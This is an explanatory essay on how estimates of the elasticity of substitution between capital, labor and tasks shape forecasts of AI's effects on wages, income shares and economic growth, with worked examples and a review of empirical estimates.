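# What Estimates of the Elasticity of Substitution Show About How Fast AI Could Displace Labor

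## What the elasticity of substitution measures

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input to production can replace another. The inputs may be machines and workers, educated and less educated workers, or the separate tasks that go into a product. Forecasts of how artificial intelligence will affect work and growth depend heavily on σ, because even a forecaster who is sure that AI will become very capable still has to judge how well an economy can do without people.

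Those forecasts differ widely. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, compare several of them. One, built on the Wharton Budget Model, predicts that AI will raise the level of output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, look further ahead and expect nearly all income to go to the owners of machines once labor stops being a bottleneck.

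Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, lists AI's ability to substitute for labor as one of several reasons predictions differ, along with the speed of technical progress, the pace of adoption and the ability of firms and workers to adapt. To separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its economic effects, Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and forecasters with strong records to predict the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The experts' disagreement over long-run outcomes was mostly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less about the pace of AI progress. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists forecast growth of about 3.5 percent a year by 2050, well below the threshold of about 30 percent a year that this literature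 commonly uses for explosive growth.

The survey did not ask respondents for a value of σ, so it cannot show how much of the gap is due to σ. The link is easier to see in formal models. Trammell and Patel's outcome requires an elasticity of substitution between machines and labor above 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3 and find that growth speeds up remarkably slowly.

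### A factory with workers and machines

Suppose a small factory employs 20 workers at $50,000 a year each and uses 20 machines that cost $25,000 a year each. The $25,000 is the user cost of capital, which includes interest, wear and the change in the machine's price over the year. The owner spends $1 million on labor and $500,000 on machines, so capital receives a third of the income.

If wages rise by 10 percent while the cost of machines stays the same, the owner will want more machines per worker, and σ measures how many more. σ is 0.5 if the factory moves to 5 percent more machines per worker, and 1 if it moves to 10 percent more. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) uses the example of a 20 percent increase, which makes σ equal to 2. In general, σ is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs divided by the percentage change in their relative price.

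The wage rise increases labor's share of income if σ is below 1 and reduces it if σ is above 1. Before the rise, the factory spent 50 cents on machines for every dollar of wages. At σ = 0.5, it now spends about 48 cents, because the higher wage outweighs the shift from workers to machines. At σ = 2, it spends about 55 cents. At σ = 1, the two effects cancel and it still spends 50 cents.

Economists call two inputs gross complements when σ between them is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. As one input becomes abundant, its share of income falls if the two are gross complements and rises if they are gross substitutes. Trammell and Patel explain gross complements with hammers and hands. A third hammer adds little for somebody with two hands, while hands gain value when hammers are plentiful.

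Computers look like a case of gross complements. A chip today holds some 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US private business income going to information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew. But this evidence compares computers with all other inputs, so it doesn't show how easily machines as a whole substitute for workers.

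### From the elasticity to income shares

To go from a small price change to a large change in the economy, one needs a formula for output. The usual choice is the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs. With capital K and labor L, output Y is

Y = [ (BK)^((σ−1)/σ) + (AL)^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

where B and A stand for the productivity of capital and of labor. When σ is close to zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers. When σ has no upper limit, the function becomes a plain sum, and enough machines can replace any number of workers. The case σ = 1 is the Cobb-Douglas function, in which each input's share of income never moves. As del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, recount, that property made it a poor tool for explaining why the labor share (the part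 of income that workers receive) has declined across advanced economies since the 1980s, and economists turned to the more general CES form.

If markets are competitive, each input earns what its last unit adds to output. Capital's share of income is then (BK/Y)^((σ−1)/σ), and labor's share is the same expression with AL in place of BK. Dividing one by the other gives

capital income / labor income = (BK / AL)^((σ−1)/σ)

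With technology held fixed, the ratio of capital income to labor income varies with K/L raised to the power (σ−1)/σ. That exponent is negative when σ is below 1, zero when σ is 1, and positive when σ is above 1.

An example shows how much capital's share of income depends on σ. According to Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital received an average of 35 percent of income in the US private business sector between 1950 and 2023, so the ratio of capital income to labor income was 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. If capital per worker increases tenfold and nothing else changes, then at σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, the ratio drops to 0.054, and capital's share falls to about 5 percent. The same calculation works for other values of σ.

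| Capital-labor elasticity | User cost of capital relative to wages, afterwards | Capital income per dollar of labor income | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/100 of its old level | $0.05 | 5% |
| 1 | 1/10 | $0.54 | 35% |
| 1.25 | about 1/6 | $0.85 | 46% |
| 2 | about 1/3 | $1.70 | 63% |
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | unchanged | $5.38 | 84% |

The difference between 0.5 and 1.25 may look small on paper. Here it separates an economy in which the owners of machines receive a twentieth of income from one in which they receive nearly half.

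The bottom row is relevant to a dispute between Albrecht on one side and Trammell and Patel on the other. Albrecht points out that saying capital's share will rise is a much weaker claim than saying it will reach 100 percent. The table supports this, since workers keep 16 percent even with perfect substitutes and ten times the capital. He also writes that perfect substitution would make labor worthless however much capital there is, but the formula does not support that. In the same case in Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), each worker still adds a fixed amount to output, and labor's share approaches zero only because capital keeps accumulating.

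The elasticity σ may not be constant. Economists usually estimate it from modest differences in prices and quantities, and those estimates may not hold over a tenfold change. Trammell and Patel suggest that a first doubling of capital might barely lower its usefulness while later doublings lower it a lot.

### The task model

In the CES function, B multiplies K, so a machine that works twice as fast counts as two machines. If σ is below 1, better machines therefore lower capital's share. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, object that describing automation this way implies that it raises the labor share, for the values of σ most researchers estimate, and that it can never reduce wages. They find neither conclusion intuitive or reliably in line with the evidence. They argue that automation transfers tasks from people to machines, and that the formula leaves this out.

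*Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) traces the task model back to a 1998 model by Zeira. In the task model, making a product requires many tasks. For a smartphone, these include designing it, making the chip and the camera, assembling the parts, managing inventory and selling the phone. The model treats substitution at two levels.

Inside a single task, machine and worker are perfect substitutes. The output of task i is

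y(i) = ψk(i) × k(i) + ψℓ(i) × ℓ(i)

where k(i) and ℓ(i) are the machines and the workers in that task, and each ψ is how much of the task one machine or one worker completes. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, gives the example of a welding robot, which for practical purposes replaces a human welder completely at the job of welding car parts. A firm simply picks whichever is cheaper per unit of the task. Restrepo concedes that this is stark: some machines need people to tend them, and some customers prefer to deal with a human being.

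Substitution between tasks is harder. For example, extra welding on a car cannot make up for missing brakes. A CES function combines the tasks into output, and its σ is the cross-task elasticity. When σ is below 1, every task is a potential weak link, meaning that it can limit total output because other tasks cannot make up for it. Jones and Tonetti note that even unlimited output in all tasks but one would leave total output finite.

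Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain substitution with two everyday examples that fit this scheme well. They describe self-checkout machines and cashiers as highly substitutable, and pilots and autopilots as complements. Both examples involve automation, but they differ in how much work remains for the person. The checkout machine takes over a cashier's task, while the autopilot takes over one part of flying and leaves the pilot with other tasks that the flight still needs.

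Research on AI still uses this set-up. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) assumes perfect substitution within the tasks machines can do and, in its main version, a cross-task elasticity of exactly 1. Jones and Tonetti share the framework but use 0.3 for this elasticity, its most important number, which makes the weak links far more binding.

### Why the capital-labor elasticity is an upper bound

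Most estimates are of the capital-labor elasticity, which is the elasticity of substitution between capital as a whole and labor as a whole. Models of AI bottlenecks require the cross-task elasticity, which is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The task model relates the two elasticities.

When wages rise, firms respond in two ways. They use somewhat more of what machines produce and somewhat less of what workers produce, to an extent that depends on the cross-task elasticity. They also switch some tasks from workers to machines. These are the marginal tasks, for which a machine and a worker cost about the same, so a small rise in wages makes the machine cheaper. Both responses raise capital per worker, so an economist who compares capital per worker with relative prices measures their combined effect.

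Restrepo derives the sum. With a single type of labor it reads

capital-labor elasticity = cross-task elasticity + (1 / capital's share) × (percentage fall in labor's task share when wages rise by 1 percent)

Labor's task share measures the range and importance of the tasks that people perform. It cannot grow when wages rise, so the added term is zero or positive.

Suppose the cross-task elasticity is 0.3 and the capital share is 35 percent. If a 1 percent wage rise shrinks labor's task share by 0.1 percent, the added term is 0.1/0.35, or about 0.29, and the capital-labor elasticity is about 0.59. If the task share shrinks by 0.25 percent, the added term is about 0.71 and the total passes 1. Capital and labor would then be gross substitutes, even though the tasks themselves would still be strong complements.

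This is why Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of the capital-labor elasticity as an upper bound on the cross-task elasticity, and use them to defend a value as low as 0.3. If the task model is right, a capital-labor estimate of 0.5 implies that the cross-task elasticity is no higher than 0.5, while an estimate of 1.25 would allow almost any value below 1.25.

The bound is looser when a small change in wages would shift more tasks between people and machines. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's version, technology fixes which tasks machines can do, and machines are strictly cheaper at all of them, so a small change in wages shifts no tasks and the two elasticities are equal. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) describes the opposite extreme. Once machines can do so many tasks that labor is no longer scarce, some people work at tasks that machines also perform, and people and machines are perfect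 substitutes there. This holds even if the cross-task elasticity is very low. The point at which it happens depends on the relative supplies of capital and labor, not on the cross-task elasticity.

A low σ offers only limited reassurance, because the capital-labor elasticity measures how firms respond to prices with the technology they have, not what happens when machines become able to do new tasks. In the simplest case, where the elasticity across tasks is 1, capital's share equals the fraction of tasks that machines perform. If that fraction stays at 35 percent, ten times as much capital leaves capital's share at 35 percent. If new technology raises the fraction to half, capital's share rises to 50 percent. Restrepo shows that automation lowers the labor share of the firms and industries that adopt it whether their capital-labor elasticity is above or below 1, though he finds it harder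 to determine whether automation raises or lowers the labor share of the whole economy.

### Five elasticities that are easy to confuse

The debate about AI involves at least five different elasticities of substitution, though writers often refer to them as if there were only one. A value for one is seldom a good estimate of another.

| Elasticity | The two inputs | The question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
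| Capital-labor | All capital and all labor, in a factory, an industry or an economy | If capital per worker grows, does capital's share of income rise or fall? |
| Cross-task | Different tasks in a product, whoever or whatever performs them | If machines make some tasks nearly free, how much do the remaining tasks hold back output? |
| AI-labor | AI systems and labor, often one kind of labor | When AI becomes cheaper, how far do firms shift from workers to AI? |
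| Compute-researcher | Computing power and human researchers, in the development of AI | Can more chips make up for a shortage of researchers? |
| Skilled-unskilled | Workers with more and with less education | When educated workers become more plentiful, how far does their pay advantage shrink? |

The capital-labor elasticity averages over very different kinds of capital, including warehouse roofs and delivery vans as well as software. It can be low overall even if the elasticity between AI and labor is high in a particular task, such as translation. A high elasticity within one task also doesn't imply that the output of that task can substitute for the output of others. Even if AI replaces translators almost perfectly, cheap translation may not make up for a lack of lawyers or electricians.

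The elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers also depends on whether it is measured within a single task or across the whole economy. *Unpacking Skill Bias* treats skilled labor, unskilled labor and capital as perfect substitutes within each task. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that, in models of this type, they are still imperfect substitutes across the whole economy because each specializes in the tasks where it has a comparative advantage.

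The elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers applies to AI research, a different part of the economy from the production of goods and services. Trammell and Korinek separate the automation of production from the automation of research because machines might replace most factory and office labor while AI research was still limited by a few scarce people, or the reverse.

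## What growth theory derives from the elasticity

Growth theorists use the capital-labor elasticity (σ) to work out what happens in the long run if capital keeps accumulating while the number of workers stays the same. The long-run outcome is qualitatively different depending on whether σ is above or below 1. Over a few decades, however, economies with σ slightly below 1 and slightly above 1 would look much alike.

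### Below 1, capital raises output only to a ceiling

When σ is below 1, the capital term in the CES function shrinks toward zero as capital grows, and output approaches AL, which is what the workers could produce if they never ran short of machines. Since labor's share of income today is (AL/Y)^((σ−1)/σ), solving for AL/Y gives the ceiling:

highest possible output / today's output = (labor share)^(−σ/(1−σ))

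With a labor share of 65 percent, the ceiling looks like this:

| Capital-labor elasticity | Output with ten times the capital (today = 1) | Output with unlimited capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 48 |
| 1 | 2.2 | no ceiling |

At σ = 0.5, ten times the capital brings output most of the way to the ceiling. At σ = 0.9, reaching half of the ceiling would take nearly 30 million times today's capital, so in practice the economy behaves as if σ were 1. A forecaster who knows only that σ is below 1 therefore knows very little about how much growth machines could bring. *Elasticity of substitution and general model of economic growth* (2025) finds a similar continuity around σ = 1 in a model where people also invest in skills. Income per head, capital's share and the growth rate all rise with σ, both below and above 1.

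The ceiling is fixed for a given technology but rises with A, the productivity of labor. According to Trammell and Korinek, rich countries have kept growing since the Industrial Revolution because technology has raised A by about 2 percent a year. Capital grows along with output and labor does not, so inventors usually have more to gain from raising the productivity of labor, the scarcer input.

### Above 1, capital can sustain growth without more workers

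When σ is above 1, capital's term comes to dominate instead, output approaches BK, and labor's share tends to zero. Doubling the machines then nearly doubles output, so growth no longer requires more workers or more productive ones.

It does require machines that pay for their own replacement. As capital accumulates, output per unit of capital falls toward a floor:

lowest output per unit of capital / today's level = (capital share)^(σ/(σ−1))

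Trammell and Korinek put US output at $29 trillion a year, and *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu 2023) puts the US capital stock at $70 trillion, or about 41 cents of output a year per dollar of capital. With a capital share of 35 percent, the floor on this ratio is about 5 cents at σ = 2 and 14.5 cents with perfect substitutes. Suppose people save a fifth of output and 5 percent of the capital stock wears out each year. At the floor, saving provides about 1 cent per dollar of capital at σ = 2 and 3 cents with perfect substitutes, but replacing worn-out capital takes 5 cents. So with today's technology, accumulation alone would eventually stall whatever the value of σ, unless people saved much more.

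If σ is above 1 and B, the productivity of capital, keeps rising, the growth rate itself rises over time. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop this acceleration. It could still fall enough to slow it, because automation shifts income between groups that save at different rates, and higher interest rates can raise or lower saving.

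They also describe an exception to the falling labor share. If machines can build machines without people, but producing consumer goods still requires both machines and labor, with an elasticity of exactly 1 between them, consumption can grow rapidly while labor's share stays constant. They set this case aside because it depends on that exact value.

### How automation changes the ceiling

The analysis so far has held the division of tasks between people and machines fixed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) let it change. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1 and that each year machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks people still perform. The share of tasks done by machines therefore approaches 100 percent but never reaches it.

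In the simulation, growth settles at a steady rate and capital's share of income levels off at about a third, so people still earn about two thirds of income even though they do a vanishing share of the tasks. Each newly automated task raises capital's share, but machines also make the output of automated tasks cheaper, and because the tasks are gross complements, buyers spend a smaller share of their income on that output. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, in which activities whose productivity grows slowly take up a growing share of total spending.

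This result depends on automation being the only form of technical progress. If machines also get better at tasks they already perform, Aghion and colleagues expect growth, capital's share, or both to rise over time. If automation is fast relative to investment, capital's share can approach 100 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar set of tasks to argue that even incomplete automation could produce an enormous one-time gain. They start from an economy that devotes equal inputs to every task, and then assume unlimited machine input in all tasks except a fraction f. Output rises by a factor of

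f^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ is the cross-task elasticity. At σ = 0.5, with a tenth of tasks left to people, output rises 100-fold. Unlimited output from the automated tasks accounts for a factor of ten, which is the ceiling formula again with f in place of the labor share. The other factor of ten comes from workers who leave the automated tasks, so that each remaining task gets ten times as many people.

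They take their range for σ from estimates of the capital-labor elasticity. If those estimates are only an upper bound on the cross-task elasticity, the gain could be smaller. At Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, the gain is still 27-fold when a tenth of tasks are not yet automated, but only 2.7-fold when half are not. This fits the argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. With a low cross-task elasticity, most of the gain comes only when automation is nearly complete, but the gain is still large.

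The speed of automation therefore matters, because a 27-fold gain would average 30 percent a year only if it arrived within about 12 years. The assumption of unlimited machine input is also optimistic, since Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

Even if σ is below 1 today, bottlenecks may not last, because growth can encourage automation. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines able to do all work are possible at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the accumulation of data and capital extends the range of tasks that machines can do. In this model, output becomes infinite within a finite time even if capital and labor are complements at every moment. Both results assume that every essential task can eventually be automated.

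### What explosive growth requires

Some authors use "explosive" to mean something stronger than growth above 30 percent a year. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but remains finite at any date. In the second, called a singularity, output becomes infinite at a particular date. Full automation of production, with steady technical progress, leads to the first case. A singularity also requires increasing returns, meaning that doubling all the inputs that investment can expand more than doubles output.

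Research can supply the increasing returns, because everybody can use the same idea at once. If machines do the research, more output pays for more machines, which produce more ideas, which raise output again. Working against this loop is the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu sum up the balance in one condition:

returns to scale in production + returns to research > 1

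Returns to scale here count only inputs that investment can expand, which include workers after full automation. Returns to research are the percentage by which productivity grows each year when research effort keeps growing by 1 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu use Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 for the US economy. Returns to scale must then exceed 0.68 to meet the condition. Erdil and Besiroglu expect a value near 1 under full automation, which is comfortably above that threshold.

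The condition is harder to meet if people still perform some production tasks. When the cross-task elasticity is exactly 1, the returns to scale equal the share of production tasks that machines perform. If that share stayed at 35 percent, fully automated research would give a total of 0.67, which is too low. If machines performed 70 percent of production tasks, the total would be 1.02, and a singularity could follow even with people performing the other 30 percent. Korinek and Suh derive a similar condition in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. These results all depend on an elasticity of 1. Aghion and colleagues point out that with any lower elasticity, the tasks left to people come to dominate and growth rates do not explode.

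Automating research alone would have a less certain effect. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if returns to research are about a third, long-run growth would rise from a third of the rate of population growth to half of it, after a burst of faster progress that could be long. They also give reasons to expect higher returns from AI researchers. Developers could run many copies of the most capable system, and estimates of the returns to research on computer chips and software are above 1. But research may need new data from the wider economy, experiments that can only happen one after another, or scarce computing power.

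Growth above 30 percent a year could also come from cheap AI workers, without any technical progress. In another of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, people invest part of their savings in AI systems that work as well as the average employee. Growth passes 30 percent if the cost of such a system, in dollars per worker, is below

$150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

At the hardware prices of the time, matching a middle estimate of the human brain's computing power would cost about $15,000 per worker, and a saving rate of 20 percent would be enough. If the estimate were ten times as high, the cost would be $150,000 and people would have to save their entire income. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies and the fall in hardware prices, which had been halving roughly every two and a half years.

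Natural resources could limit growth even if machines replaced people completely. Trammell and Korinek note that resources receive less than 5 percent of income. If the elasticity between resources and other inputs is 1, and only production is automated, long-run growth equals productivity growth divided by the resource share. With a resource share of 5 percent, productivity growth of 1 percent a year would give output growth of 20 percent, which is far above any rate in the history of rich countries but below the 30 percent threshold. If resources and other inputs are gross complements, resources eventually limit output more severely. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that available land and energy would let output grow about a hundredfold without any gain in efficiency, which is enough for about 17 years of growth at 30 percent.

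Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth. They give five of them a 10 to 33 percent chance each of blocking it: regulation, inputs that investment cannot expand, slow automation, unreliable AI systems and faulty output statistics. They give the other four, which include a preference for human services and the limits of physics, a 1 to 10 percent chance each. These chances can't simply be added, because several objections are strong only if σ is low and so would tend to succeed or fail together. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI that can do most or all work arrives. This estimate rests on their judgment of the objections, not on the growth models alone.

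### When wages fall

Wages can rise even when labor's share of income falls. At σ = 2, a tenfold increase in capital cuts labor's share from 65 to 37 percent but roughly triples output, so the wage rises by 76 percent.

Trammell and Korinek prove more generally that if capital and labor are the only inputs, and doubling both doubles output, more capital never lowers wages. Each extra machine adds less output than the one before, which reduces the return on every existing machine. Because capital and labor together receive all of output, the income that the machines' owners lose goes to workers. The wage stays the same only if capital and labor are perfect substitutes, because each extra machine then adds as much as the one before.

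The conclusion reverses if AI counts as extra labor. If AI systems did as much work as the human workforce while the stock of buildings, vehicles and other equipment stayed the same, effective labor would double, equipment per unit of labor would halve, and the wage would fall. The table compares the two cases, starting from a labor share of 65 percent.

| Capital-labor elasticity | Wage after capital grows tenfold (today = 100) | Wage after effective labor doubles, other capital fixed |
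|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 184 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 213 | 55 |
| 1 | 224 | 78 |
| 1.25 | 211 | 83 |
| 2 | 176 | 90 |

A low capital-labor elasticity protects labor's share of income when machines are plentiful, but it makes workers worse off when AI adds to the supply of labor and capital becomes scarce. Someone who cites a σ of 0.5 as reassurance about wages is therefore assuming that AI resembles equipment more than it resembles workers.

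Most AI systems probably fall somewhere in between, and then the AI-labor elasticity matters too. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI separately from other capital and finds that AI lowers wages only at AI-labor elasticities above the range that it treats as empirically supported. A simple rule shows why the threshold can be high. If other capital is fixed and works with a combination of AI and labor, more AI lowers the wage only when

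AI-labor elasticity > (elasticity between other capital and the combination) / (other capital's share of income)

With a capital share of 35 percent, the threshold is about 1.4 if the elasticity for other capital is 0.5, and about 2.9 if it is 1. Both thresholds exceed 1, so AI and labor can be gross substitutes without AI reducing wages.

The losses in the right-hand column may also be temporary. When labor becomes plentiful, equipment earns a higher return, so people invest in more of it. Once equipment has doubled too, the wage returns to its original level. Trammell and Korinek compare this with the arrival of immigrants who have the same skills as the existing population.

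Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, describes two ways wages could fall permanently. In one, natural resources are too scarce to equip a growing number of robots, and the robots replace people almost perfectly. Perfect replacement would mean an infinite capital-labor elasticity. Trammell and Korinek's formulas suggest that if natural resources earn 5 percent of income and technological progress only improves machines, wages still rise as long as this elasticity is below 20.

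The other possibility is that owners move capital out of equipment that helps workers and into robots that work alone. In Trammell and Korinek's example, where capital's share is 35 percent in the part of the economy that employs people, wages rise only if labor's productivity there grows at least a little more than half as fast as the productivity of robots. This shift can lower wages even without a shortage of resources, and a single capital-labor elasticity can't be used to predict it.

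Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. They rank tasks by complexity, measured by the computing power a machine needs to perform them, and assume machines can do every task below a limit that rises over time. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, as the finite capacity of the brain suggests, machines eventually do all of them and the wage falls to what a machine earns, however much people save. Wages can begin to fall before machines can do every task. In an example with ten units of capital per worker and a cross-task elasticity of 0.2, wages climb until machines can do about four fifths of the tasks, then drop by around 85 percent before machines can do the rest.

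If task complexity has no maximum, wages may rise forever, depending on the speed of automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, including σ = 0.5, faster automation raises long-run wage growth until machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 percent, investment can't keep up with automation, and wages collapse. A different σ would change the 9 percent threshold but not the 18 percent threshold, which depends on how fast capital can grow. Adding a fixed natural resource to the model rules out perpetual wage growth, because investment then slows and automation eventually outpaces it.

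The elasticity alone does not determine how far the wage would fall. Korinek and Suh fit a production function to today's economy and hold one of its parameters fixed as machines become perfect substitutes for labor. Trammell objects that other choices fit today's data equally well but give a completely different wage after full automation. In Restrepo (2025), *We Won't be Missed*, the wage instead converges to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, while labor's share goes to zero. That value depends on how much work a unit of computing power can do and what it could earn elsewhere, and estimates of the capital-labor elasticity do not measure either of these.

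## Estimates from national and industry data

To estimate the capital-labor elasticity (σ), economists look for times, industries or countries in which labor became more expensive relative to machines, and measure how far production shifted toward machines. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow did this in *Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency* (1961), which also brought the CES production function into common use. They compared the same industries across countries with very different wages. If firms hire until the last worker adds as much to output as that worker costs, the CES function implies

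output per worker = wage^σ × A^(1−σ)

where A is the productivity of labor. If A is the same everywhere, a country with 10 percent higher wages has about 5 percent more output per worker at σ = 0.5, and 10 percent more at σ = 1. Most of their estimates were somewhat below 1.

The method's weak point is its assumption about A. If some countries have higher wages because their workers are proportionally more productive, output per worker rises one for one with wages, and the method gives σ = 1 whatever the true value is.

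Most later studies follow a country or an industry over time. They use the ratio of capital to labor, and the wage relative to the user cost of capital, including taxes. The CES function links these series:

growth of K/L = σ × growth of (wage / user cost) + (1−σ) × growth of (A/B)

B is the productivity of capital, so the last term is the effect of biased technical change. Nobody observes A or B directly.

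### Why the same data fit many elasticities

Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that researchers cannot infer σ from such data without also assuming something about A/B, because for any value of σ, some path of technical change fits the data perfectly. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, compare this to estimating a demand curve from prices and quantities alone, when shifts in either supply or demand could have produced the same figures.

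*Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) reports growth rates for the US private sector between 1987 and 2021. Capital grew 1.7 percent a year faster than labor, while wages grew 0.9 percent a year faster than the user cost of capital. Capital income per dollar of labor income therefore rose by 0.8 percent a year. Total productivity grew by 0.58 percent a year, and labor received 59 percent of income on average. Putting these figures into the equation at two values of σ gives the following results.

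| Percent per year | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the productivity of labor (A) | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Growth in the productivity of capital (B) | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| Effect of capital accumulation on capital income per dollar of labor income | −1.7 | +0.6 |
| Effect of biased technical change on the same ratio | +2.5 | +0.2 |
| Total change in the ratio | +0.8 | +0.8 |

Both columns fit the data exactly, but they lead to opposite forecasts. If σ is 0.5, investment in more machines raises labor's share of income, and the share fell only because technical change strongly reduced it. If σ is 1.5, that investment by itself lowers labor's share, and it caused most of the decline.

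Statistical estimates of σ also depend on what is assumed about biased technical change. Raval (2019), in *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?*, estimated σ for US manufacturing from 1970 to 2010 under three assumptions. The estimate was 1.9 with no bias, 0.56 with bias at a constant rate, and 0.69 with bias at a changing rate. Allowing for bias also made the estimates much less precise. With bias at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 1.07, which includes both very strong complements and mild substitutes.

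### Allowing for biased technical change

Early studies of US time series often assumed that technical change was neutral, meaning that A and B grew at the same rate. Oberfield and Raval cite a 1976 paper by Berndt that found an elasticity of 1 under this assumption. The assumption pushes estimates toward 1 because, when income shares are stable, capital per worker grows about as fast as wages relative to the user cost of capital. Without a term for biased technical change, only σ = 1 fits that pattern.

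Pol Antràs tested how much the assumption of neutral technical change mattered in *Is the US Aggregate Production Function Cobb-Douglas?* (2004). According to Raval, Antràs also found an elasticity of about 1 under that assumption, but only 0.6 to 0.9 once A and B could each grow at their own constant rate. In those estimates, the productivity of capital fell by 1.3 to 1.6 percent a year. Klump, McAdam and Willman (2007) also put σ below 1, but found that the productivity of capital rose by about 0.4 percent a year. Raval attributes most of this difference to the prices of capital goods, which fell more steeply in Antràs's data. The choice of data therefore affected the estimate of σ less than the estimate of bias, and both matter for forecasts.

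Grossman and Oberfield object that a steady trend in A/B is still an assumption, and that researchers can't test it against the data without already knowing σ. They add that the trend may absorb most of the long-run movement in wages and capital, leaving only short-run fluctuations to identify σ. Firms can't rebuild a factory in a year, so these estimates may understate σ over decades.

León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) tested estimation methods on artificial data from economies with a known σ. The true value was difficult to recover, but they did better when they estimated the production function together with the conditions for hiring labor and using capital, so that a single σ had to fit output and both inputs at once. They later applied this joint method to US data and got estimates from 0.44 to 0.72, according to Chirinko and Mallick (2014) in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor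 Shares, Long-Run Growth, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*. Herrendorf, Herrington and Valentinyi (2015) used a similar method by sector and found a σ of 0.75 for services, 0.80 for manufacturing, 1.58 for agriculture and 0.84 for the economy as a whole.

The joint method still assumes that productivity follows a smooth trend. Young finds that productivity and input ratios in US industries wander without returning to a fixed trend, and argues that the method is unsuitable for such data.

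### Long-run movements in 35 industries

Chirinko and Mallick deal with the short-run problem by filtering their data, which cover 35 US industries from 1960 to 2005. They relate the growth of capital per unit of output to the growth of the user cost relative to the price of output, after passing both series through a low-pass filter. The filter is a weighted moving average that largely removes fluctuations lasting less than eight years. Their main estimate of σ is 0.41, with a standard error of 0.03.

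The estimate falls to 0.23 without the filter and to 0.19 with only the short fluctuations. These lower estimates support the concern that ordinary annual data understate long-run substitution, though correcting for this still leaves σ far below 1.

The authors handle technical change by comparing industries within the same year, which removes any change common to all of them. The remaining danger is that technology improved faster in industries where capital became cheaper. They test for this in several ways:

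- Adding a separate time trend for each industry changes the estimate by less than 0.03.
- Using only the variation in the user cost that comes from a federal corporate tax rate gives 0.45.
- Comparing capital with labor instead of output, which cancels neutral technical change, gives 0.33.

They also calculate that measurement error could hide a true value of 1 only if it made up at least 60 percent of the variation in the user cost. None of these tests can rule out every form of biased technical change, but an error large enough to produce an estimate of 0.4 when σ is actually above 1 would have to go undetected by all of them.

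The assumption that σ is the same in every industry matters more. When Chirinko and Mallick estimate each industry separately, they find 0.08 in food products and 0.65 in oil and gas extraction. The average across industries, weighted by capital, is 0.66. For a group of six that includes construction, trade, finance and other services, the average is 0.86. Finance, insurance and real estate is the only industry whose estimate is not clearly different from 1. The figure of 0.41 may therefore be too low for office and service work, which AI is likely to affect early.

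### Falling capital productivity

Young uses more recent data, covering 61 US industries from 1987 to 2021, and a different assumption. He lets productivity grow at different rates in different industries and years, but assumes that the remaining shocks to the productivity of capital, labor and intermediate inputs are unrelated to one another. Each value of σ then implies a particular pattern in how inputs and productivity move together, and he looks for the value whose pattern best matches the data.

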